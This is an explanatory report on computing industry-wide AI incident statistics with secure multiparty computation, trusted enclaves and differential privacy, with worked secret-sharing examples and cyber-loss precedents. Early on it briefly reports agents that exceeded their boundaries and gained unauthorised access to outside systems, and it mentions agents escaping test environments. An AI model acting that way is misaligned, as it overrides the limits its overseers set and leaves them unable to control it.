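# Secure multiparty computation, differential privacy and trusted enclaves for industry-wide AI risk statistics

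## What would be counted, and why developers withhold the inputs

The companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, keep private records of safety incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), along with their own private estimates of how likely something worse is. An industry-wide risk statistic is a single figure computed from the private data of several of these developers, such as the total number of safety incidents in a year. Insurers and security researchers want such figures, but the developers do not want to share the underlying data, least of all with one another.

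Three techniques could in principle produce the figure without exposing any one company's numbers. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. A trusted enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that the machine's own operator cannot read it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any published result, which the publisher meets by adding random noise. A much older method is to have a trusted third party collect the raw data from every contributor and publish only the aggregate.

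### The figures themselves

The simplest statistic would be a yearly total of incidents, but even that needs a definition. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident when an AI system was involved and harm followed, while other definitions include near misses. The choice has legal consequences, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out, drawing on consultations with 23 experts on security incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only when there is harm, so the duty doesn't apply if an attacker hijacks an AI agent without hurting anyone. A total that counted near misses would include such cases.

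The statistics could also count safeguard failures, such as a filter letting a dangerous request through or an agent getting out of its test environment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported incidents in which their agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Those reports don't show whether other developers had no such incidents or had some and didn't disclose them. An industry-wide count would at least indicate whether few or many developers had them.

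Some of the most interesting figures are opinions. Suppose each developer privately puts a probability on its next model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. The median and the spread of those estimates, without names, would show whether the developers broadly agree. If the estimates ran from a tenth of a percent to twenty percent, somebody would be badly wrong, and outsiders would have learned that without knowing who. (The lowest and highest values would still be two developers' exact estimates, minus the names.)

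A proper incident rate is harder to calculate than a count because each developer would have to contribute its usage as well as its incidents, and usage is also commercially sensitive. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare an index of frontier AI incidents with an index of frontier AI usage, and warn that both indices are biased.

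To see what a total adds, suppose six developers, A to F, have 3, 0, 12, 5, 1 and 20 incidents in a year, for a total of 41. From its own count of zero, developer B could conclude that the problem is rare. Once it knows the total, it knows that the other five averaged about eight incidents each, and it has to ask whether it is safer than they are or worse at noticing incidents. Developer E, with one incident, cannot tell whether it was a freak event or a common one. Real developers are in much the same position. Trout and colleagues describe them as having deep data on their own failures but no breadth, while the academics and nonprofits who track the whole field rely on public reports, which are biased and short on detail.

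A reader who sees only the total of 41 incidents cannot tell that developers C and F account for 32 of them. Six companies with about seven incidents each could produce the same total but would call for a different response. The count also doesn't explain why the incidents happened. The incident database that Trout and colleagues have in mind would record the type of system, whether the event happened before or after deployment, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and forensic material such as logs of the tools an agent used. An engineer needs the root cause and forensic material to fix a fault, but the count is still of some use to a regulator or an insurer who wants to know whether things are getting worse.

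### Why developers keep the inputs to themselves

Safety data reveal how a company works. The clearest evidence comes from self-driving cars, where companies have withheld safety records for longer. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), practitioners say the main thing that stops them from sharing data is the risk of leaking design knowledge. Even the choice of which events count as safety-critical reflects a company's approach to safety, and one participant thought an outsider could work out from the data how all the sensors were designed. Another said the data could reveal unreleased models and prototypes. The logs of a frontier AI model are probably at least as revealing.

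Security is a separate concern, because a detailed account of a break-in can help later attackers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for exchanges between the government institutes that test AI models, treats detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies as too sensitive for the wider network of institutes. Such reports could spread knowledge of the companies' vulnerabilities and raise the risk of model theft. The proposal allows for sharing less detailed versions. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might provoke an incident at a company that has to report, solely to make the report disclose something confidential.

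Developers also withhold data to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Wrongful-death suits over AI systems had been filed by 2025, and a record of near misses would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Trout and colleagues doubt that even well-designed voluntary schemes will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, which is a striking concession because many insurers contributed to the report. They therefore think governments will have to mandate some disclosure.

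Competition law is the reason developers give most readily in public. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn price fixing, market division and limits on output almost automatically, and they judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reviews the kinds of cooperation AI companies might want and concludes that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious problems. A joint pause in development is much riskier because it restricts output.

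According to Felstead, uncertainty about antitrust law deters companies from sharing information. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views. As a remedy, Felstead looks to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from the antitrust laws. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. However, Trout and colleagues report that Congress has repeatedly let the 2015 Act lapse, which weakens the precedent.

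The legal obstacle may not be the main one. American insurers already have an antitrust exemption that allows them to pool claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, they have still tended to hoard the data because each thought its own records gave it an edge in pricing.

Sharing only a computed total addresses some of these reasons better than others. Trade secrets and security weaknesses are mostly in the details, which a count leaves out. A count also omits prices and release dates, which Felstead worries about competitors exchanging, so the antitrust risk should be lower than for an exchange of full reports. A company's reputation is safe as long as nobody can trace the number back to it. Liability hardly changes, because a court can still demand the logs in the developer's files, and a company that agrees to count its near misses has to start writing them down.

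### Proposals, and no statistic yet

The idea of applying these techniques to AI accidents goes back at least to March 2023, when Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggested in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that consortia could pool "information about model safety and accidents". Some of them worked at OpenMined, a nonprofit that has run pilots of such tools with AI developers and governments. They described two arrangements. In one, a group holding data that a developer wants would take part only if the developer pooled its safety information in return. In the other, members of a consortium would contribute accident reports anonymously, and the system would verify that each report came from, for example, a real employee of a particular institution. Their motivating case was the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, when many unverified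 screenshots of the chatbot's odd behaviour appeared on Twitter and some turned out to be fake. The proposal is only two short paragraphs long and doesn't specify a statistic or a protocol.

Three years later, the idea had gained priority but was not much more specific. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field should do first. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper's preferred remedy is a dedicated organisation modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that banks and energy companies already use. It lists privacy-preserving incident sharing among several projects to pursue if no such body exists. This project would use anonymisation, aggregation and access control to let organisations share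 details with trusted peers or a coordinating body. The paper also ranks hardware enclaves fourth for importance, but as a way to protect model weights, code and data.

Pustozerova and colleagues come closer to a design. They recommend standardised reports without narrative text, with categories coarse enough that each contains a fair number of reports, and they discuss releasing the results with differential privacy. Trout and colleagues call anonymised, aggregated incident data a public good and regard anonymising it as "an eminently solvable engineering problem". But they ask for a shared insurers' database and a voluntary one at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and both would rely on a trusted third party. Felstead focuses mostly on developers disclosing incidents directly to each other.

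The research literature contains these proposals, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a risk statistic computed across AI developers by MPC, inside an enclave or under differential privacy. Developers may have run a private trial. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. Competing firms in other industries have computed similar statistics on their cyber losses, so the lack of a published result is not due to the lack of a working method.

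### The five parts of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) supplies the usual vocabulary for the protection a developer would be asking for. Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that each party learns the agreed result and nothing else. The paper's example is a secret ballot, in which everyone should know the true count and nobody should know how anyone else voted. An industry total is like a ballot with six voters, which is an awkwardly small number.

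They divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy means that others can compute on the data without seeing them. In the example, whoever adds up the figures never learns that developer C had 12 incidents. MPC and enclaves both provide input privacy. MPC relies on mathematics and on the participants not all colluding, while an enclave relies on its hardware and the code inside it.

Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the published result to a contributor's data. Input privacy does not ensure this. If A, B, C, D and E add up their figures after the total of 41 is published, they get 21 and know that F had 20, even if the protocol has no flaws. Finer categories increase the risk, because a category with only one incident points to a particular contributor. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which someone submits crafted reports and then combines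 them with the published aggregates to infer details of a competitor's incident. Differential privacy helps protect output privacy but makes the published results less accurate.

Output verification assures developers that the program ran the agreed computation, for example that it added six numbers and did not also save a copy of them. Enclaves support this with attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies exactly which software the enclave is running. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement, for instance to publish monthly totals instead of yearly ones. Bluemke and colleagues single out MPC for flow governance because it can give several parties joint control over any use of the data, with cryptography preventing unauthorized uses that a contract could only penalize.

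That leaves input verification, which means assurance that what a contributor submitted is true and comes from that contributor. Cryptographic signatures can establish the source. Establishing the truth is harder because of what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem, which is that people often cannot trust one piece of information without seeing others that came with it. A bar will not accept a birth date cut out of a driving licence as proof of age. Similarly, developer C's figure of 12 is only as believable as the logs behind it, which C wants to keep private. The traditional solution is an auditor who sees everything, but the auditor then holds a great deal of sensitive information, and someone else has to oversee them.

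None of the three techniques can show that a reported number is true. If C had 12 incidents and reported 2, even a flawless protocol would return 31.

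## Secure multiparty computation: adding up numbers nobody else sees

MPC usually begins with secret sharing, splitting a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when someone combines enough of them. Suppose the six developers want to calculate their total number of incidents, which is 41, but none will show its own count to anyone. Three organisations have each agreed to run a server for them.

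### Splitting a count into shares

The servers do all their arithmetic modulo 1,000, which means that they keep only the last three digits of any result. Developer A had 3 incidents. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 999, in this case 417 and 288, and then works out which third number brings the sum back to 3. The answer is 298, because 417 + 288 + 298 = 1,003. A sends one of these shares to each server over an encrypted connection. The other five developers do the same, and the servers end up with these numbers:

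| Developer | Private count | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 417 | 288 | 298 |
| B | 0 | 650 | 121 | 229 |
| C | 12 | 93 | 574 | 345 |
| D | 5 | 806 | 742 | 457 |
| E | 1 | 239 | 31 | 731 |
| F | 20 | 564 | 868 | 588 |
| Subtotal, modulo 1,000 | | 769 | 624 | 648 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the subtotal. The subtotals 769, 624 and 648 add up to 2,041, so the total is 41. Adding across the rows would give the same total, but it would expose each developer's count.

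The only information server 1 has about A is the number 417, which A picked at random without regard to its count. Server 3's share depends on the count, but also on two random numbers that server 3 never receives. Servers 1 and 2 could not determine the count even by combining their shares. The missing share would be 298 if A had 3 incidents, 307 if it had 12 and 315 if it had 20, and nothing in their two shares makes any of those values more likely than the others. The servers could recover A's count only by combining all three shares.

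*SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of MPC protocols, calls this kind of guarantee information-theoretic because it holds however much computing power an attacker has. The encrypted connections are weaker in this respect, because someone who recorded all three of A's messages and later broke the encryption would have the count.

The modulus has to be larger than any plausible total. With a modulus of 1,000, a total of 1,041 incidents would come out as 41. Real systems use much larger moduli. *CryptDough* (2026), a recent MPC engine for data analysis, uses 64-bit shares, which can represent numbers up to about 18 quintillion.

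Modular arithmetic also lets a developer distort the total, since entering 999 would lower it by one. *Prio* (2017), an influential design for collecting statistics from large numbers of users, addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer would attach a proof that its number lies between, say, 0 and 200, though a false number within that range would still pass.

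### Letting some shares go missing

If server 2 breaks down before publishing its subtotal, the total is lost. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by making the number the height of a line at position zero. Developer A, whose number is 3, picks a random slope, say 400, and takes the line with that slope and a height of 3 at position zero. The servers receive the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. This time the arithmetic is modulo 1,009, a prime, because recovering the count can involve division, which works reliably only when the modulus is prime. The three heights are 403, 803 and 194 (1,203 less 1,009).

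Two points fix a line, so any two servers can work out its height at zero. Servers 1 and 2 double the first height and subtract the second, and get 806 − 803 = 3. One server alone learns nothing, because a line through its single point could have any height at zero. To compute the industry total, each server adds up the heights it received from all six developers. These sums lie on another line, whose height at zero is the total, 41.

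With more servers, the developers can use a curve instead of a line. It takes t points to determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, so they can choose how many shares are needed. But servers that collude need only that many shares too. With a line, any two of the three servers could pool their shares and read A's count, whereas additive sharing would require all three.

### Adding encrypted numbers

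The developers could also encrypt their counts instead of splitting them. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted values (ciphertexts) without decrypting them. For example, anyone can combine a ciphertext of 3 with a ciphertext of 12 to get a ciphertext of 15. But an ordinary scheme has a single secret key, and whoever holds it could decrypt every submission. The developers would therefore want to split the key.

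*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) describes a protocol for organisations that are jointly training a model, and the same protocol would work for incident counts. Each organisation generates its own piece of the secret key, and together they produce one public key. They encrypt their numbers under the public key and send them to an aggregator, who adds up the ciphertexts without seeing any of the numbers. Then every organisation applies its piece of the key to the encrypted total, and combining these partial decryptions reveals the total. As long as they all follow the protocol, all but one of the organisations could pool their information and still learn nothing about the last one's number beyond what the total and their own numbers imply.

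The decryption step had a serious weakness. Earlier researchers had shown that if a scheme of this kind sometimes decrypts incorrectly, participants can use the errors to recover the secret key, and that several mainstream software libraries were vulnerable. The defence is to add a large random error, known as smudging noise, during decryption. This makes the ciphertexts bigger, which hardly matters for six counts a year, but the developers would have to check that their library includes the defence.

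Splitting the key also takes more messages. For a group of industrial plants, *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) counts one message per contributor plus two for each key holder who must take part. Six developers would need 8 messages with a single key holder and 14 if four of them had to join in the decryption.

### Why sums are cheap and comparisons are not

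Servers can add secret numbers without communicating, since each one works on its own shares until the end. Multiplying two secret numbers x and y requires communication, because the product includes server 1's share of x times server 2's share of y, which neither server can compute alone.

The standard solution, which Donald Beaver devised, uses random material that the servers prepare in advance. They hold shares of two random numbers a and b, and of the product c = ab, without knowing any of the three. To multiply x by y, they reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. The product is then

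xy = c + db + ea + de,

and each server can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set of a, b and c and requires the servers to exchange messages.

Comparing two numbers takes more work because a share doesn't reveal the size of the number it came from. C had more incidents than A, yet server 1 holds 93 for C and 417 for A. To find out who had more, protocols based on arithmetic typically convert the shares into shares of each binary digit, then work through the digits, multiplying as they go.

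Most of the overhead can come from the preparation. *SoK* (2026), a survey about combining cryptographic machine learning with differential privacy, measured a two-party protocol that protects against cheating and found that the preparation needed about 1,000 times as much communication as the computation itself. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, a proposal from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for pooling data on cyberattacks, Hogan, Luther and colleagues also attribute most of the overhead to communication.

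The risk statistics that are easiest to compute are therefore those that reduce to sums, and several common ones do. A histogram of incidents by type is one sum per category. An average is a sum divided by six, the number of developers. For the standard deviation, each developer can square its own count locally and submit the square as a second number. The squares in the example add up to 579, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.1 around an average of 6.8. An industry-wide incident rate takes two sums, total incidents and total usage, if the developers are willing to publish total usage. The number of developers with more than ten incidents is also a sum, because each developer can submit a 1 if it had more than ten and a 0 otherwise.

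A maximum or a median takes more work to compute than a sum because it depends on how one developer's number compares with another's, which no developer can work out alone. The developers could approximate the median with less work by agreeing on ranges in advance. Each would put a 1 in the range that contains its own estimate of, say, the biological-weapons risk. The totals for each range would show which one contains the median, but they would also show how many estimates fell into each of the other ranges.

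### Finding the same incident at several developers

If one attacker tricked the models of both C and F, the total of 41 may count a single campaign twice. Private set intersection protocols find the items that several private lists have in common without revealing the rest.

*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a version that uses Shamir's scheme to find items on at least t of the lists. For every item on its list, each organisation computes a share of the number zero. The curve behind that share comes from a keyed hash, a scrambling function that always gives the same output for the same item and key. If the threshold is three, three organisations with the same item hold three points on the same curve, and an aggregator who combines the points gets zero. Points from different items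 almost always give another number. The aggregator can spot a match without learning what the item is, and it notifies the organisations concerned.

They tried this on a week of connection logs from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions, looking each hour for outside internet addresses that had contacted at least three of them. The aggregator has to try every combination of three institutions. An average of 33 institutions took part each hour, which makes 5,456 combinations, while six developers would make 20. On a server with 80 cores, the matching took a little under three minutes on average and a little over seven at worst. The best previous method would have taken days.

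AI incidents would be harder to match than internet addresses, because two developers who describe the same attack in different words would get different hashes. They would have to match on something exact, such as an attacker's address or the text of a malicious prompt. Arpaci and colleagues also warn that a participant can add an item to its list just to see whether others have it, and that protocols designed to withstand cheating don't prevent this.

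Developers may not need the matched items to compute a risk statistic. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) includes variants that output only the number of items in common, or that number and the sum of values attached to those items. The variant with the sum takes about twice the resources of an ordinary intersection.

### How many may collude, and what they may do

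An MPC protocol's guarantees hold as long as no more than t of the n computing parties collude, and beyond that they may fail completely. De Viti and colleagues distinguish protocols that need an honest majority, where t is less than half of n, from those that can tolerate a dishonest majority, often with as many as n − 1 colluding parties. With three servers, the additive example keeps the counts private from any two, while the Shamir example, which needs an honest majority, keeps them private from only one.

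The guarantee also depends on what the conspirators do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also change the messages or send false ones. If server 3 publishes 748 instead of 648, the total becomes 141, and the simple additive protocol would not detect the change. Server 3 learns nothing about any developer by doing this, but the total is wrong.

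Under Shamir's scheme, two points are enough to recover the total, so the servers can catch this by checking that the third lies on the same line. Many additive protocols use a message authentication code instead. The servers hold shares of a secret number α that none of them knows, and shares of both x and αx for every value x. A server that adds 100 to its share of x would also have to add 100α to its share of αx. It can't work out 100α, so the check fails and the protocol stops.

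These defences require extra computation. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) compares the same summing protocol under both assumptions, with ten intermediate servers and lists of 50,000 numbers. Protection against malicious parties made each contributor's computation take about six times as long, and the aggregator's between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long.

*Prio* keeps inputs private as long as one server is honest, but it stops contributors from corrupting the total only if every server is honest. A developer mainly worried about exposing its data might accept that, but a regulator who planned to act on the total probably wouldn't.

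### Who should run the computation

The six developers could compute the total themselves, using additive shares or a key split six ways. Each developer's count would then stay private unless the other five colluded. Those five could work it out anyway by subtracting their own counts from the published total, so no arrangement can offer better input privacy.

But every developer would also have a veto. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites build a joint key by passing it along a chain, and each site adds its own contribution. Encryption barely affected accuracy, with every coefficient in the statistical model matching its unencrypted value to within about two trillionths. Every site has to take part in each decryption, though, so one absent site would block the result. A developer that went last could even work out the total and withhold its part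 from the rest if it didn't like the number.

*Tulva* (2026) belongs to a line of work on encryption in which any t of K key holders can decrypt. If any four of the six developers could decrypt, the process would still work with two absent, but four colluding developers could also decrypt any single submission.

The same tension exists in secret-sharing protocols. According to De Viti and colleagues, most of them stop when they detect cheating, so a cheater can stall the computation repeatedly. A protocol can guarantee that everyone receives the output only if a majority of the parties are honest. Some protocols identify a cheater whenever they stop. This could be quite an effective deterrent among six well-known companies, since none would want a reputation for blocking a safety statistic.

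The alternative is to hand the computation to a few servers. De Viti and colleagues advise using the smallest group that meets the security requirement, because communication often grows faster than the number of parties and the best-developed software is mostly for two or three parties. The servers should belong to organisations with little reason to collude, such as a government AI institute, a university and an audit firm. Three servers rented from one cloud company, or that one court order could reach, would give much less protection than three independent ones.

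Veugen, Spini and Muller (2025), in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs*, object on similar grounds to an earlier design with two aggregators, which in effect become a trusted third party if they collude. Their protocol needs an honest majority among the contributors, and the three acknowledge that whoever controls admission could let in enough malicious participants to form a majority. They put that attack out of scope by assuming that everyone knows how many parties there are. Six developers who know each other could easily check the number.

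A developer that fails to submit causes less trouble than a missing server. If D drops out, the servers add up five rows instead of six and publish 36. They must fix the list of contributors before releasing anything, because publishing 36 one day and 41 the next would reveal D's count. Dropouts are harder to handle when contributors mask their numbers with random values that should cancel out, because a missing contributor leaves some masks uncancelled. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) studies protocols with a second round of messages, in which the remaining users recover the sum of the inputs that arrived and nothing else. The protocols work only if a minimum number of users remain.

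### Releasing a sum only when enough developers contribute

If C were the only developer with incidents in some category, the sum for that category would be C's count. Veugen and colleagues built their protocol to prevent this disclosure among organisations that pool sightings of cyber threats. Each organisation enters a whole number, which is zero if it has seen nothing, so nobody can tell who contributed. The protocol first reveals how many entries are above zero, then reveals the sum only if that number reaches a quota. In the running example, five of the six counts are above zero, so with a quota of four the protocol would reveal the total of 41.

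The protocol counts contributors by working out from each party's number whether it is above zero. Each party splits the binary digits of its number into secret shares, and the parties jointly check that every digit is 0 or 1. If each party declared for itself whether its number was above zero, B could enter 0, declare otherwise, and help to unlock a sum that should have stayed hidden.

A number is zero only if all its binary digits are zero, but testing this directly would take a long chain of multiplications. So each party also submits the number of 1s among those digits, written in binary, and then the number of 1s in that count, also in binary. For any number up to 127, this leaves two digits to test, which takes one multiplication. The parties also check that each count matches the digits it came from.

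B can still get around the quota by entering a 1 when its true count is 0, which raises the number of contributors, and then subtracting its invented incident from the published total. Veugen and colleagues accept that no protocol can detect a false entry of this kind. The quota must therefore exceed the number of likely conspirators, as *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) shows for a related protocol. With a quota of four and two conspirators, a released sum might cover only two honest developers. The related protocol applies its quota to each element of a list separately, as a histogram would require.

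Larger systems use a simpler rule. In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which builds on *Prio*, two servers share their subtotals only once an agreed number of contributions have arrived. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a standard for this kind of system, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues), which was still a draft in October 2026. A companion draft, the IETF's *DAP-Taskprov* (2026), includes the minimum number of contributions among the privacy settings. These rules count submissions, so a developer that submitted a value of zero would count towards the minimum. They suit large numbers of contributors better than an industry with six developers, where the minimum can't be higher than six.

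### Measured running times

The closest experiment to an industry-wide risk statistic is Cordova Niewold's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation*. It simulated organisations that each held four private numbers about their security weaknesses. The program combined these into a score for each organisation and computed the average, the number of scores above a threshold, a group alert and the maximum. The table compares its results with those of other recent implementations.

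| Implementation | Computation | Parties | Security model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordova Niewold | Average, threshold count, alert and maximum | 5 | Semi-honest, honest majority | 0.03 seconds |
| Cordova Niewold | Same | 10 | Same | 0.10 seconds |
| Cordova Niewold | Same | 50 | Same | 5.9 seconds |
| Veugen and colleagues | 1,000 sums with a quota | 3 | Semi-honest with some checks against cheating, honest majority | About 5 seconds |
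| Veugen and colleagues | Same | 20 | Same | About 350 seconds |
| *Setup Once, Secure Always* | Contributor's work in summing lists of 50,000 numbers | 10 intermediate servers | Semi-honest | About 8 milliseconds |
| *Setup Once, Secure Always* | Same | 10 intermediate servers | Malicious | About 49 milliseconds |
| Arpaci and colleagues | Aggregator's work in matching up to 144,045 addresses per institution (average hourly maximum) | 33 on average | Semi-honest | 170 seconds |

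Finding a maximum takes more work than computing a sum, but with one score from each of ten organisations it is still quick. The work grows steeply as more organisations join. In Cordova Niewold's tests, the data exchanged rose from under 1 megabyte with five organisations to 475 megabytes with fifty, and an attempt with a hundred failed because the computer couldn't start enough threads. That isn't much of a concern for six developers. Even at the speed that Veugen and colleagues measured with 20 parties, about three sums per second, a histogram with 50 categories would take about 17 seconds.

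Some of these figures make the methods look faster than they would be in practice. Cordova Niewold ran all the parties on a single machine, as did Veugen and colleagues, so their times leave out network delays. *CryptDough*'s wide-area tests impose a delay of 20 milliseconds for a message and its reply, so a protocol with 100 rounds of messages would spend two seconds waiting. *CryptDough* is up to 4.7 times as fast as MP-SPDZ, the widely used software on which Cordova Niewold ran the experiment, but its times for protocols that stay secure when most parties are dishonest exclude preparation time.

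The choice of protocol can affect speed as much as the hardware does. When De Viti and colleagues sorted 1,024 numbers with three parties and protection against one malicious party, some protocols took about 35 times as long as the fastest. Computing a median would require sorting, though far less of it for six numbers.

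## Cyber-loss statistics computed this way among competing firms

The closest precedent for an industry-wide AI risk statistic comes from corporate cybersecurity, where companies keep quiet about break-ins for much the same reasons that AI developers keep quiet about incidents. In 2020, MIT researchers nevertheless got a group of large companies to add up their losses from cyberattacks, using a platform called SCRAM, short for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020).

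### The 2020 computation

In SCRAM, each company runs a program that exchanges encrypted data with a central server over a network. The server adds up the companies' encrypted figures, and every company has to apply its own key before anyone can read the total. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, the researchers regarded this requirement as the source of the system's security, since each company can refuse to unlock anything except the agreed result.

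*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), which proposes a more elaborate platform for sharing threat data, calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. People entered the data by hand on terminals with no network connection, the software could only count and add, and the researchers had to choose the statistics in advance. A central entity combined both the keys and the data.

The participants averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The researchers wanted large companies because these could spare staff to help write the questions and collect the answers internally. Each company reported which security measures it had adopted from a standard list by the Center for Internet Security. It also listed its monetary losses from cyberattacks over two years and the defences that had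 failed in each attack.

Accounts differ on how many companies took part. MIT News reports seven companies and 50 incidents. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) also reports that seven companies supplied data, but that the computation covered six firms, 171 security measures and 49 incidents. One company's data was probably left out, since *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* mentions a firm that had formatted its input wrongly. The 50 could then be 49 rounded up, or include an incident from the seventh company. The researchers don't seem to have confirmed either explanation.

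Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate over unauthorised ports, and failing to manage the logs that record activity on a company's systems. The result for ports was the most surprising. Every company said that it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them caused many of the expensive losses. A company that had suffered one of these attacks might have put it down to its own carelessness, but the pooled figures showed that the defence was failing more widely. (They could also mean that some companies had overstated how well they blocked ports.)

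Companies had often refused to give such data to a trusted third party, because someone might break into its systems or it might disclose the data by accident. Encryption dealt with that objection, but many of the firms the researchers approached, though interested, wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing. The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies for later rounds, enough to put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing.

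### Twenty-five firms in one sector

*Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) reports a later computation using data from 25 members of a single information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), a body through which companies exchange warnings about cyber threats. The researchers kept the ISAO's name secret because the results were sensitive. The 25 firms had combined revenues of just over $23 billion, about as much as the average participant in the 2020 computation had alone.

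Each firm rated how fully it had implemented 22 security controls, such as multifactor authentication and offline backups. It also reported how many incidents had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, the total loss, and up to five controls that had failed in each incident. The computation then released these figures for the group:

| Released output | Number of figures |
|---|---|
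| Average maturity of each control | 22 |
| Number of firms giving each of four ratings, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", for each control | 88 |
| Total number of incidents | 1 |
| Number of times each control had failed | 22 |
| Total losses | 1 |
| Losses attributed to each control | 22 |
| Number of incidents in each of five loss bands | 5 |

All 161 figures are sums or averages. When a firm blamed several controls for an incident, the method divided the loss equally among them.

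The group reported only four incidents, from three firms, with total losses of $580,000. The average control was 78% mature, between "largely" and "fully" implemented. Participants had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that the firms willing to spend time on the exercise already took security seriously. Reynolds and colleagues agree that the results probably describe the sector's leading firms rather than the whole sector.

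### Building the Defense Gap Index

The researchers wanted each firm to be able to estimate its own risk from the group's results. Their model is

P × L × G = R,

where P is the average number of incidents per firm per year, L is the average loss per incident, and R is the firm's expected annual loss. G is the Defense Gap Index, which is 1 for a firm with average defences and rises as its defences get weaker. Four incidents among 25 firms over two and a half years give a P of 0.064, and L is $145,000. A firm with average defences should therefore expect to lose about $9,280 a year. Reynolds and colleagues call this the "fair price" of an insurance premium, before the insurer's own costs and profit.

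To calculate G, the researchers first assigned each control a weight. Firms had attributed losses to only five of the 22 controls, and the researchers gave those five 75% of the total weight, in proportion to the losses. Evaluating employees' skills, which accounted for $325,000 in losses, received 42%. Multifactor authentication accounted for $15,000 and received 1.9%. The other 17 controls shared the remaining 25% equally, at about 1.5% each.

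A firm then works out how far its own rating for each control is from the group's average, multiplies each gap by the control's weight and adds up the results. A total of −30% means that, after weighting, its defences are 30% weaker than average.

The last step turns this percentage into a multiplier. The researchers assumed that larger losses go with weaker defences and that losses rise exponentially as defences get worse. They placed a loss of $450,000 at 30% below average, the average loss of $145,000 at zero, and a loss of $50,000 at 15% above average. The curve they fitted is

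G = e^(−4.796x),

where x is the firm's deviation written as a decimal. At 35% below average, a firm would expect to lose about $49,700 a year, more than five times the average. At 35% above, it would expect to lose about $1,700. (Reynolds and colleagues also give $778,917 as the expected cost of a single incident for a firm 30% below average. Their formula gives about $611,000 there, and the larger figure fits 35%.)

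The positions of those points are guesses, because the computation released losses and maturity ratings separately and nobody knew how good the defences of the three firms with losses were. The curve is sensitive to these guesses. The fitted curve gives a multiplier of 4.2 for a firm 30% below average, but a curve through only the average and the $450,000 point would give 3.1, and one through only the average and the $50,000 point would give 8.4.

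Reynolds and colleagues admit that the method takes "a bit of art mixed with science", and they argue that a little real data is better than none. That seems fair for a first attempt. But one of their key findings, that the firms with the weakest security gain the most from improving it, follows largely from the exponential curve they assumed.

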